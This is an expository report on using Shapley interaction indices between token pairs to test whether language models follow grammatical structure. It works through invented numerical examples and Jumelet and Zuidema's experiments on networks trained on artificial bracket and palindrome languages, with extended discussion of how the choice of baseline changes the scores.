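# Shapley interaction scores between tokens as evidence of linguistic structure in language models

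## How two tokens are scored together

A Shapley interaction score measures how much two inputs to a machine-learning model change its output together, beyond the sum of what each changes alone. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what its members earn jointly. Since about 2020, researchers have computed these scores for pairs of tokens and compared them with grammatical analyses of the same sentences to find out whether the model's computation follows the grammar.

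Most methods for explaining a prediction give each token an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the output. These scores can show that *awful* pulled a film review towards "negative", but they don't show joint effects separately. In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) use the sentence "he is a green hand", where *green* and *hand* together mean a novice, though neither word means that alone. An attribution method still gives each word its own score. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) point out that a large score may come from the word itself or from its interaction with a neighbour, and that the attribution doesn't show which.

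The loss matters for studying grammar because grammar consists mostly of relations between words. A verb takes its number from a subject that may be six words back, and *not* reverses the meaning of a later word. If a model uses these relations, removing one of two related words should change the other's effect on the output, and a score for pairs might detect that change.

### Two kinds of tree, two kinds of model

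Linguists draw these relations in two main ways. A dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In *The waiter brought cold soup*, *cold* depends on *soup*, while *soup* and *waiter* both depend on *brought*, which as the main verb depends on nothing. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so *cold* is one link from *soup*, two from *brought* and three from *waiter*. A constituency tree shows phrases nested inside larger phrases. *Cold soup* is a phrase inside *brought cold soup*, which is itself a phrase inside the sentence.

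A dependency tree is easier to compare with pair scores than a constituency tree because it already consists of pairs of words. A researcher can check directly whether linked words interact more than unlinked ones. A constituency tree groups words into phrases, so the natural check is whether words inside a phrase interact more with each other than with words outside it.

The language models in these comparisons are of two kinds. A masked model such as BERT learns to predict a hidden token from the words on both sides of it, while an autoregressive model such as GPT-2 learns to predict the next token from the words to its left. This difference limits which words can interact. When GPT-2 predicts the word after *The waiter brought cold*, only those four words can interact to influence the prediction. When BERT predicts the hidden word *cold* in *The waiter brought cold soup*, *brought* can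 interact with *soup*.

### The output with some words missing

Every score in this family is computed by removing some of the tokens and running the model again. If N is the set of all n tokens in the input and S is any subset of N, the value function v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the tokens in S. So v(N) is the output on the full text, and v(∅) is the output with all tokens removed.

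The output has to be a single number, which the researcher must choose. Zhang and colleagues use the predicted class's score before the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which converts raw scores into probabilities. This choice can affect whether two words appear to interact. Suppose two words each add 1 to a raw score of 0, and together add 2. They don't interact on that scale. In a two-class model, the same outputs as probabilities are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, so the second word now seems to add less than the first, an interaction produced by the softmax.

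Researchers must also choose something neutral to put in place of a removed token, because a language model cannot easily process a gap, and closing the gap would shift every later word to a new position. This stand-in is called the baseline. It may be a vector of zeros, a padding token (normally used to fill out short inputs), or a word drawn at random from a corpus. The baseline is part of the definition of v, so changing it gives the same model on the same sentence a different value function and changes every score below. This report discusses the families of baselines, and how much they differ in practice, with the experiments on artificial languages.

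The definitions use an invented example in which a sentiment model scores the phrase *not very good*. Positive numbers mean praise and negative numbers mean complaint. The table lists the model's output for each selection of words, along with a second quantity, the pure effect.

| Words kept | Output v | Pure effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
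| not, very | −1 | 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −3 |
| very, good | 3 | 1 |
| not, very, good | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The pure effect of a set is whatever remains of its output after subtracting the pure effects of all the smaller sets inside it. *Very* and *good* together score 3; *good* alone accounts for 2 of that and *very* alone for nothing, which leaves 1 for the combination. Mathematicians call these quantities the Möbius transform of v, and write

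a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of tokens in S. Adding up the pure effects of all sets inside S gives back v(S) exactly, so the right-hand column holds the same information as the middle one, sorted by which words produce it. The last row shows how that works: without a three-word effect the full phrase would score −1, and the model's actual output is −0.4, so the three words jointly contribute 0.6 that no pair among them explains.

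In principle, these terms fully describe the joint effects of the tokens. But a sentence of n tokens has 2ⁿ terms, so a 20-token sentence has more than a million, compared with only 190 pairs. The interaction indices compress these terms into a shorter list of scores in different ways.

### The Shapley value

The oldest compression goes all the way down to single tokens. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With tokens as the players, the recipe is to start from an empty input, add the tokens one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output moves when token i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the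 average movement over all orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S+i) − v(S) ), summed over all S without i.

The Shapley value of *not* is the average change it makes to the output across the six orders in which the three words can be added. In two orders, *not* comes first and changes the output by −1. In one, it follows only *very* and again changes the output by −1. In one, it follows only *good* and lowers the output from 2 to −2, a change of −4. In the other two, it comes last and lowers the output from 3 for *very good* to −0.4, a change of −3.4. The average is −2.3. The same procedure gives 0.7 for *very* and 1.2 for *good*, and the three values add up to −0.4, the output for the full phrase.

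The same Shapley values can be calculated more quickly from the pure effects, because the Shapley value divides each pure effect equally among the words that produce it. The value for *not* is its own −1, plus half of the −3 it shares with *good*, plus a third of the 0.6, which gives −1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −2.3.

The Shapley value is appealing partly because it is the only attribution that meets four requirements. The values of all tokens must sum to the model's output with every token present minus its output with none (efficiency). Two tokens that behave identically must receive the same value (symmetry). A token that always adds the same amount, whichever other tokens are present, must receive that amount (dummy). If two models' outputs are added together, each token's value must be the sum of its values for the two models (linearity).

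The model scores *good* at 2 on its own, but the word's Shapley value is 1.2. A reader who saw only the Shapley values −2.3, 0.7 and 1.2 would conclude that *not* is strongly negative and *good* is mildly positive. The reader couldn't tell from the list that *not* reverses the effect of *good*, because each interaction is split into halves or thirds and added to the scores of the individual words.

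### The second difference

To bring it out, compare what *good* does with and without *not*. Alone, *good* raises the output from 0 to 2. After *not*, it lowers the output from −1 to −2. The difference between those two effects is −1 − 2 = −3. In general, for tokens i and j and any set S of other tokens that remain in the input, the pairwise interaction is the second difference

Δ(i, j; S) = v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S).

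In a given context, the interaction between tokens i and j is the effect of adding j when i is present minus the effect of adding j when i is absent. Swapping i and j gives the same value. If the two tokens act independently in that context, the interaction is zero.

Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, interpret a positive value as complementarity between two players and a negative one as redundancy. Between words, a negative value can also reflect reversal. Two synonyms of *good* in one sentence might well be redundant, since the second adds little to the first, but *not* and *good* also have a negative value because *not* reverses the effect of *good*. The size of an interaction is therefore often more useful than its sign in comparisons with grammar. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, measure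 an interaction's significance by its absolute value.

A pair's second difference depends on which other tokens are present. With *very* in the phrase, the interaction of *not* and *good* is −0.4 + 1 − 3 + 0 = −2.4, somewhat weaker than the −3 without it. In a sentence of 20 tokens, each pair has 262,144 contexts, one for every subset of the other 18 tokens. An index for pairs has to average over these contexts, so it must assign a weight to each.

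### Two ways to average

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, developed the mathematical tool from which the oldest answer comes, and in the same work defined an index for two players. It is now the pair case of the Shapley interaction index, or SII:

SII(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δ(i, j; S), where the sum is over all sets S of tokens that contain neither i nor j.

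According to Fujimoto and colleagues, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered Owen's index twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it from pairs to groups of any size. Early on, analysts used the index to study decisions with several criteria, where two criteria may overlap or reinforce each other.

The weight on each context is the probability that exactly those tokens come before i and j when the pair is treated as a single player and shuffled at random among the other tokens. The second difference is computed with those tokens present. In a three-word phrase, the third word comes before the pair half the time, so the contexts with and without it each get a weight of ½.

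The Shapley-Taylor interaction index, or STII, is much younger. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed it with neural networks in mind, and gave negation in sentiment analysis as a motivating case: if a network shows no interaction between *not* and the word it modifies, they argue, the network needs fixing. For pairs the formula is

The Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII) scores tokens i and j together as STII(i, j) = Σ [ 2 · |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · Δ(i, j; S), summed over all sets S of tokens that exclude i and j. Here n is the number of tokens in the input, and Δ(i, j; S) is how much the effect of adding i to S on the model's output changes when j is also present.

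Here i and j stay separate in the shuffle, and the second difference uses only the tokens that come before both of them. A third word comes before both i and j in a third of the orders, so the context with that word gets a weight of ⅓ and the context without it gets ⅔.

| Pair | Δ, third word absent | Δ, third word present | SII | STII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not–good | −3 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −2.8 |
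| very–good | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| not–very | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In every row, the two contexts differ by 0.6, which is the pure effect of the three words together. Each pair's score is its own pure effect (−3, 1 and 0 for the three pairs) plus a share of this three-word effect, and the indices differ only in the size of that share. SII adds half (0.3) to each pair, for a total of 0.9 across the three pairs. STII adds a third (0.2) to each pair, so the shares add up to the original 0.6.

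The same holds for longer inputs. The pure effect of a group of t tokens enters the score of each pair inside the group with a weight of 1/(t − 1) under SII and 2/(t(t − 1)) under STII. The two indices are equal if the model has no pure effects from groups of more than two tokens. A pure effect of ten tokens counts five times as much in an SII score as in an STII score.

Both SII and STII can be calculated by keeping each of the other tokens with some probability p, removing the rest, and averaging the expected second difference over p. SII weights all values of p equally, while STII gives more weight to low values, which leave inputs with most of the words gone. In a sentence of 20 tokens, STII puts about 71 per cent of its weight on contexts that keep fewer than half of the other 18 tokens, and SII about 47 per cent. The context with no other tokens gets 10 per cent under STII and just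 over 5 per cent under SII. This difference affects how far to trust either index on text, because an STII score depends more on the model's behaviour with fragments.

### What each index gives up

Linearity, symmetry and the dummy property extend to pairs of tokens, and both indices satisfy them. Together with efficiency, these properties determine the weights for single tokens but not for pairs, so each proposal adds a different condition.

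Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, added a recursive axiom. It requires a pair's score to equal one token's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the example, *not* has a Shapley value of −3.7 when *good* is always present and −1 when *good* is always absent. The difference, −2.7, is the pair's SII score. This is an intuitive reading of "interaction", but Fujimoto and colleagues found the general form of the axiom technical and "tailor-made", and derived the index from other assumptions.

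SII gives up efficiency, the property that all the scores sum to the model's output. Its single-token terms are the ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the full output of −0.4. The pair scores add another −1.1, bringing the total to −1.5. To make the total match the output, one has to subtract half of each pair score from each of the two tokens' values. That leaves *very* with −0.1 of its own, although the model's output for *very* alone is exactly 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this sort of result. They argue that SII inflates interactions, which distorts the single-token terms and sometimes gives them the wrong sign.

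STII keeps efficiency but replaces recursion with an axiom about models that consist of one pure effect. Under this axiom, groups smaller than the one producing the effect get no share of it, unless they are of the largest size the index reports. When an index stops at pairs, single tokens therefore keep their solo effects (−1, 0 and 2 in the example), and the rest is divided among the pairs. The solo effects add up to 1 and the pair scores to −1.4, which gives the total of −0.4. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that a token's Shapley value equals its solo effect plus half of each of its pair scores. For *good* that is 2 − 1.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, where the −1.4 comes from its pairing with *not* and shows the reversal.

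Averaging can also cancel out an interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a function that outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are present and 0 otherwise. With more than two inputs, no single input can produce a 1 alone, so the output depends entirely on interaction, yet SII gives every pair a score of zero. With three inputs, a pair's second difference is 1 when the third input is absent and −1 when it is present, and SII weights the two cases equally, so they cancel. STII gives each pair ⅓. A low pair score is therefore poor evidence that two tokens don't interact.

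STII has weaknesses of its own. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, complain that it judges a single token only by what it does in an empty input and leaves the pairs to mop up everything else. In their example 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each adds one unit to the result, and every pair loses a tenth of a unit to friction. One would expect a pair score near −0.1. SII gives 0 and STII gives +0.1, as though the colleagues helped one another. Their own index, Faith-Shap, chooses the single and pair scores whose sums come closest to v(S) over all subsets S, with an exact match for the empty and the full input, and it puts the pairs at −0.091. (For *not very good* its pair scores are the same as SII's.)

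The disagreement between the two indices probably matters less for grammar than for accounting. A comparison with a dependency tree usually depends on which pairs score higher than others, so inflating every pair's score by the same amount would not affect it. But the inflation is largest for pairs that belong to large interacting groups, which are common in sentences. The two indices can therefore rank pairs differently in real sentences, although they rank the pairs in *not very good* identically.

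One limitation they share: both scores are symmetric, while a dependency link has a direction, from head to dependent. SII and STII can suggest that *cold* and *soup* belong together, but they cannot show which of the two is the head. (Baniecki and colleagues propose directed scores, which separate the influence of i on j from that of j on i.)

### From a strong interaction to a grammatical relation

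On the usual dependency analysis of *not very good*, *not* and *very* both depend on *good* and are not linked to each other. The scores fit this analysis well. The linked pairs have SII scores of 2.7 and 1.3 in absolute size, and the unlinked pair has 0.3. If a real model showed this pattern over thousands of sentences, one might infer from the strong interactions that it uses these grammatical relations, and the experiments on language models test that inference.

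Interaction scores don't always match grammatical relations. A model might handle a grammatical relation and still show little interaction between the two words, because the effect needs a third word or because the interaction is positive in some contexts and negative in others and cancels out. A strong interaction can also reflect a real joint effect in the model that has no basis in grammar. When Dhamdhere and colleagues applied STII to a network trained on film reviews, they found a large score between *crisp* and the opening *A* in the phrase "A crisp psychological drama", equal to 0.48 of the total change in the output. Neither word depends on the other in a dependency tree, as both attach to *drama*. The researchers attribute the score to *crisp* counting for more at the very start of a review, which *A* signals.

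Three explanations other than linguistic structure could account for an entire experiment's results. The simplest is proximity. Words that depend on each other tend to be close together, and a model may simply combine neighbouring words. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, found that STII falls steadily as the distance between two tokens grows, in both GPT-2 and BERT. Any score that falls with distance will agree with a dependency tree to some extent, whether or not the model has learned syntax. Experiments can control for this by comparing syntactically linked and unlinked pairs that are the same distance apart.

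Co-occurrence is harder to rule out, because words that form a phrase also often appear together, and a model could treat a combination as a unit just because it is common. Singhvi and colleagues address this by comparing two types of fixed expression. The words in *near miss* often occur together but keep their usual meanings, while the meanings of both words in *close call* depend on the idiom. If only co-occurrence mattered, the words in both types should interact about equally.

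Removing words can also distort the scores. A second difference combines four outputs, and at least three of them come from inputs with one or more words missing, often most of the words. Jumelet and Zuidema warn that a model may behave erratically on such inputs because they resemble nothing in its training data. Suppose that, in the example, the model's output for *not* and two blanks changes from −1 to −2, while its other seven outputs, including the one for the full phrase, stay the same. The SII score for *very–good* falls from 1.3 to 0.8, and the score for *not–very* rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Under STII the two scores also become equal, at about 0.87. A single odd output for a fragment has made the pair with a grammatical link indistinguishable from the pair without one.

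## Artificial languages whose rules are known

Nobody can check whether an interaction score for two words in an English sentence is right, because nobody knows for certain which pairs of words a language model uses. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore trained small networks on artificial languages whose rules fit on one line. A network that makes no mistakes in such a language has presumably learned its rule, and the rule determines which symbols belong together. An interaction score passes the test if it ranks those pairs above the others.

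They call such a network a grey box. The task limits what the network can be doing, but nobody has worked out how its weights do it. (A glass box is a network that a researcher builds by hand and so understands completely.)

### Networks that make no mistakes

For each language, Jumelet and Zuidema generate well-formed strings from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules that each have a probability. They corrupt copies of these strings as little as possible and train a network to distinguish the well-formed strings from the corrupted ones, using 80 per cent of the strings for training and the rest for testing.

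| Language | Rule | Example | Strings | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | the first two symbols are the same, the rest are random | `aabcb` | 1,000 | 20 |
| Dyck-2 | brackets of two types nest properly | `()[]` | 15,000 | 20 |
| Palindromes | the second half mirrors the first, in capitals | `abBA` | 5,000 | 18 |

The identity rule uses three letters. To damage a string, the researchers change one of its first two symbols, so that `aabcb` becomes `cabcb`. Dyck-2 nests brackets up to four deep, so a network must keep track of which brackets are still open. To damage a Dyck-2 string, the researchers change one bracket to any of the other three. The palindromes use ten letters, with capitals in one half so that the two halves have separate symbols.

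The networks are tiny LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. Each has a single layer and a memory of 20 numbers. All reach 100 per cent accuracy on the training and test strings. Small transformers, which share the architecture of BERT and GPT-2, gave similar results, but the published figures are for LSTMs.

### Average Relative Rank

The researchers treat the comparison with the grammar as a search problem. For each token that has a grammatical partner, they rank all of its interactions and look at how high the partner comes. The Average Relative Rank, or ARR, is

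ARR = (1/|I|) Σ R(i, j) / (n − 1), summed over the pairs (i, j) in I,

where I is the set of linked pairs, counted once from each side, n is the length of the string, and R(i, j) is the rank of j among the interactions of i, from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest.

Take `()[]`, in which the first bracket belongs with the second and the third with the fourth, and suppose that some method has produced these scores:

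| Bracket | with 1st | with 2nd | with 3rd | with 4th | Partner's rank | Divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3rd | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4th | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |

The average is 0.75. The score of 0.2 between the last two brackets counts twice, once for each bracket. Its two ranks differ because the third bracket's other interactions are stronger than the fourth's. Ranking n tokens from 0 to n − 1 requires including each token's score with itself, which here is 0 and comes last. Including this score matters in a string of four tokens but hardly at all in a string of 20. Jumelet and Zuidema put the ARR of a random matrix at about 0.5.

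Because ARR uses only ranks, a partner that wins by a hair earns the same 1 as a partner that wins by a mile.

### Cheaper ways to score a pair

SII and STII compete with several other scores. The simplest, group ablation, removes both tokens from the full input and records the change in the output:

Γ(i, j) = v(N) − v(N without i and j).

Group ablation takes one extra run of the model per pair, while exact SII scores need a run for every subset of the tokens. However, its formula does not subtract the effect each token has alone. In the invented example *not very good*, group ablation gives −2.4 for *not–very*, 0.6 for *very–good* and −0.4 for *not–good*. The score with the largest magnitude belongs to *not–very*, the only pair without a grammatical link.

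Archipelago first finds pairs of tokens whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and merges these pairs into sets so that each token belongs to only one set. It then scores each set I by giving the model only the tokens in that set: Γ(I) = v(I) − v(∅). This is roughly group ablation in reverse, since it measures the effect of adding a group to an empty input.

The remaining methods use calculus. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the output, and its entry for two inputs measures how the effect of a small change in one depends on the value of the other. Jumelet and Zuidema square this entry to get a score, and they also try a variant, Hessian × Input, that multiplies by the inputs. Neither needs a baseline. But a classifier's output often flattens out once the network is confident, so the derivatives shrink towards zero even for important inputs. Integrated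 Hessians avoid this by adding up second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the real input. The method applies Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for single inputs, to its own result, so the score for inputs i and j is how much i contributes to j's contribution.

### What fills the gap

A simple example of how much the interaction score depends on the baseline is a model with two numerical inputs and the output f = x₁ · x₂. Removing an input at the point (1, 1) means replacing its value of 1 with the baseline value.

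| Baseline | Both kept | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Neither | Second difference | Group ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

With only two inputs, SII and STII both equal the second difference, so the score for the same model at the same point is 1, 0 or 4, depending on the baseline. In general it is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), the product of the differences between the inputs and their baselines. If either input equals its baseline, the score is 0 and the interaction is hidden. In the last row, changing one input flips the output and changing both restores it, so group ablation shows no effect.

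Jumelet and Zuidema sort baselines into four types. A static baseline is a fixed replacement, such as a vector of zeros or a padding token. They also try a fixed swap that follows the rules of the language. In Dyck-2, the swap exchanges round and square brackets without changing whether each one opens or closes. In the palindromes, `abBA` might become `cdDC`.

Blanks of either kind produce inputs unlike the training data. Training puts no pressure on the network's output for three brackets and a vector of zeros. Deleting the token doesn't help much either. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) gives the example of removing *is* from *This movie is great*, which leaves an ungrammatical string.

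Expected baselines use real strings in place of blanks. The researcher draws a complete string, uses it as the static baseline, computes all the scores, and averages over many draws. The strings can come from the well-formed group or the damaged one.

An interventional baseline fills the gaps with random symbols, chosen without regard to the symbols still present, and averages the model's outputs. The random symbols may follow the overall frequency of each symbol or its frequency at that position, or they may all come from one training string (the joint version). SII, STII and group ablation are weighted sums of outputs, so averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the outputs. The joint version can therefore differ from an expected baseline only in which strings it draws on and in sampling error.

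Observational baselines replace removed tokens with fillers that fit the remaining ones. If the closing partner of an opening round bracket is removed, the filler will usually be another closing round bracket. The resulting inputs look normal, but the filler largely restores what was removed. Jumelet and Zuidema cite a causal argument against this, which is that removing a token should also remove its dependence on the rest of the input, and a fitted filler restores that dependence. Fitted fillers are also hard to obtain for real text, but in these small languages the researchers could generate every string up to a given length and select those that overlapped with the remaining symbols.

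### Which combinations found the rules

On Dyck-2, the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice among the better scores.

| Score | Zero vector | Bracket swap | Expected, well-formed | Expected, damaged | Interventional, joint | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| STII | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
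| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | 0.554 | – | – |

SII scores close to chance when the baseline is a zero vector and perfectly when it is the bracket swap. With any single baseline other than zero, the scores of SII, STII and group ablation differ by at most 0.1. The Hessian and Hessian × Input need no baseline, but they score only 0.413 and 0.542.

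The other two languages change the order of the baselines, as the SII scores show:

| Baseline | Identity rule | Dyck-2 | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.70 | 0.555 | 0.472 |
| Fixed swap | – | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| Expected, well-formed | 1.00 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Expected, damaged | 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| Interventional, overall frequency | – | 0.876 | 0.804 |
| Interventional, frequency by position | – | 0.885 | 0.817 |
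| Interventional, joint | – | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Observational | – | 0.989 | 1.000 |

Taking fillers from well-formed strings works better than the fixed swap on palindromes but worse on Dyck-2, probably because of where the linked symbols are. In palindromes of the same length, the first letter always pairs with the last and the second with the second-last, so fillers taken from another palindrome for a linked pair match each other. The paired positions vary between Dyck strings, so two fillers taken from another string often don't match. Fillers drawn one at a time match only by chance, which would explain why the two frequency-based versions do worse in both languages.

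On the identity rule, the calculus-based and set-based methods do better than their Dyck scores suggest. The plain Hessian reaches 0.93, higher than any other method with a zero-vector baseline. Integrated Hessians score 1.00 with well-formed strings as the baseline and 0.31 with damaged ones, while Archipelago scores 0.24 and 1.00. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that these two methods consistently fail to find the right interactions. That is fair for Dyck-2 and for the palindromes, where Integrated Hessians peak at 0.693 and Archipelago at 0.717, but too strong for the identity rule.

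If every filler behind the observational figures came from a well-formed string that agrees with all the remaining symbols, every filled-in string would be well formed. A perfect classifier would then give the same answer for all of them, and all interactions would be zero. The 0.989 must therefore depend on damaged strings among the candidates, fillers that fit only some of the remaining symbols, or small differences in the raw scores that the network gives to different well-formed strings.

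### Why swapping brackets works

A short example makes the perfect score with the bracket swap look less impressive. An ideal classifier outputs 1 for well-formed strings, such as `()[]`, and 0 for the rest. Swapping only the first bracket gives `[)[]` and swapping only the second gives `(][]`, both of which are malformed. Swapping both gives `[][]`, which is well-formed. With the other two brackets in place, the second difference for this pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

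If exactly one of the other two brackets has been swapped, the string is malformed whatever happens to the first pair, and the second difference is 0. Averaging over the contexts with SII's weights gives 4/3 for each of the two matched pairs and 1/3 for each of the four unmatched pairs. STII gives the same numbers here. Matched pairs also score higher in longer strings, because a swap changes a bracket's type but not its place in the nesting. A string therefore stays well formed exactly when, in each matched pair, both brackets are swapped or neither is.

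This is the last row of the table for x₁ · x₂. The researcher has built the rule "partners must agree" into the baseline, and the scores then recover it. Jumelet and Zuidema say that the mapping depends heavily on the nature of the Dyck task and that they don't see how it would carry over to natural language. A comparable swap for English would have to replace a subject and its verb with another pair that agrees, and writing such swaps for every construction would require already knowing the grammar.

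The same string suggests why zero vectors do so badly. Suppose the network treats any blank as an error. Its output is then 1 for the complete string and 0 for everything else, which amounts to a single pure effect of all four brackets together. SII divides that effect equally, so every pair gets 1/3, the ranking contains no information about the rule, and we would expect an ARR near 0.5. That score would not mean SII was inaccurate, because a network that rejects every incomplete string has no pairwise structure under that baseline.

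Archipelago's 0.528 with the bracket swap may have a related cause. Unmatched brackets also interact, though less strongly, so a method that groups interacting pairs into sets can easily put the whole string into one set, and then it can't tell the pairs apart.

The reported results for Group ablation contradict its printed formula. By that formula, swapping the matched pair in `()[]` changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0, while swapping an unmatched pair, which breaks the string in two places, changes it by 1. Matched pairs should therefore rank last and the ARR should be near 0, but the reported value is 1.000. The same contradiction appears for palindromes (1.000) and the identity rule (1.00), both with well-formed baselines. Jumelet repeats the formula in the thesis.

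A reversed sign would explain all three high values, since 0 is greater than −1, but not the fourth case. When the baselines for the identity rule are damaged strings, removing the first two symbols always breaks the string, so the printed formula should rank that pair first and the reversed one should rank it last. The reported ARR is 0.53, which fits neither. A full second difference, taken with all other symbols present, would also explain the three high values but not the fourth case. Until someone resolves this mismatch, the good results for group ablation are weak grounds for using it, as printed, in place of SII.

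### What perfect accuracy proves

The test relies on the inference that a network with perfect accuracy must be using the pairs that the grammar links. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that spurious shortcuts could not solve the task completely. The strength of this argument depends on the language.

Any network that classifies every string correctly under the identity rule must combine the first two symbols in some way other than adding a separate score for each. Suppose a network did only add the two scores, and accepted any string whose sum was above some cut-off. The sums for strings beginning with `aa` and `bb` would have to be above the cut-off, and the sums for those beginning with `ab` and `ba` below it. This is impossible, because the two accepted sums have the same total as the two rejected ones.

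In Dyck-2, by contrast, a well-formed string has as many opening as closing brackets of each type. Changing any single bracket into another breaks this balance for at least one type, so every damaged string in the experiment has unequal counts. A network that counted brackets and ignored their order could therefore reach 100 per cent accuracy in training and testing, yet it would wrongly accept `[)(]`.

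The interaction scores are better evidence on this point than the accuracy. For a pure counter, the exact SII scores on `()[]` under the bracket swap are 1 for the first bracket and its partner, 1 for the two opening brackets, and 0 for the first and last brackets. The partner only ties for first place, so a counter could hardly average 1.000 over many strings. The networks had therefore probably learned something about nesting, although their training data didn't require it. The same argument doesn't work for the palindromes, because in `abBA`, a network that only checked for one `A` per `a` and one `B` per `b` would produce the same interactions under the letter swap as a network that compared positions.

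Other work gives reason to distrust perfect test scores in general. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) trained recurrent networks to 100 per cent accuracy on the training and test sets of simple languages. For each network, the researchers then built a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states) that imitated it, and checked the strings on which their successive approximations disagreed. Some networks, including one trained on balanced parentheses, misclassified strings that were in neither set.

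A wider range of damaged strings would help. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) uses random strings for half of its negative examples and creates the other half by making a random, usually small, number of edits to well-formed strings. Random strings alone are often so unlike well-formed ones that a network can reject them without learning the rule. Two edits can turn `()[]` into `[)(]`, which has the same number of each bracket, so a network that only counts brackets would fail on such data.

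The masked strings also differ from those in training. A damaged string in training has one error, but swapping half the brackets in a string of 20 usually produces several. An ideal classifier would give the palindromes an ARR of 1 under the letter swap, and the network's 0.933 for SII suggests that it is sometimes wrong on such strings.

Even an ARR of 1.000 does not show how a network keeps track of its brackets, because SII depends only on outputs. Two networks with the same outputs on every masked string have the same scores, even if they work differently inside. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that this is a real possibility for Dyck languages, since transformers can predict equally well with very different attention patterns, many of which look nothing like the stack of open brackets that a textbook solution would use. The Amsterdam experiments can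 show that a network's outputs respond to matching brackets as pairs, but more evidence is needed to call a score faithful to the network's inner workings.

One alternative is to start from models whose internal mechanisms are known. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with such models, including some in which features interact or cancel out. The correct attributions follow from each model's design, so they don't have to be inferred from accuracy.

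### Looking for a neutral stand-in

A poor baseline can hide or invent interactions, so Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, try to compute a good one, starting from the pure effects. Their example is the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the point (3, 4). With the baselines 2 and 3, which make the product zero, there is one pure effect, w, and it belongs to the pair. With a baseline of 1 for both inputs, the same function has four: 2w for the empty input, −4w and −3w for the single inputs, and 6w for the pair. The Shapley values change from w/2 for each input to −w for the first and 0 for the second. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that m wrong baseline values can split one such effect into as many as 2ᵐ.

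They conclude from this that the best baseline is the one that leaves the fewest sizeable pure effects, and they train the baseline values to shrink the effects of small groups. On artificial arithmetic functions with known answers, the learned baselines gave correct Shapley values for every input, compared with 83 per cent of inputs for zeros and 66 per cent for a method that fits the fillers to the remaining inputs. They also masked parts of 20 images of handwritten digits and measured how much of the pure effects survived or newly appeared. Zeros scored 1.17, fitted fillers 0.38 and learned baselines 0.22, where lower is better.

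These tests used images, tables and formulas, not text, and the rule works poorly for the bracket experiments. Even for the short string `()`, the bracket swap has four pure effects: 1 for the empty input, −1 for each bracket and 2 for the pair. A blank that the network treats as an error has only one, for the complete string, so it is the better baseline by the standard of Ren and colleagues. Yet on longer strings the blank gives every pair the same score, while the swap identifies every bracket's partner. The simplest account of a model's outputs therefore does not necessarily show which tokens are related. The two baselines also measure different things, since a swap shows the effect of changing a token and a blank shows the effect of removing it.

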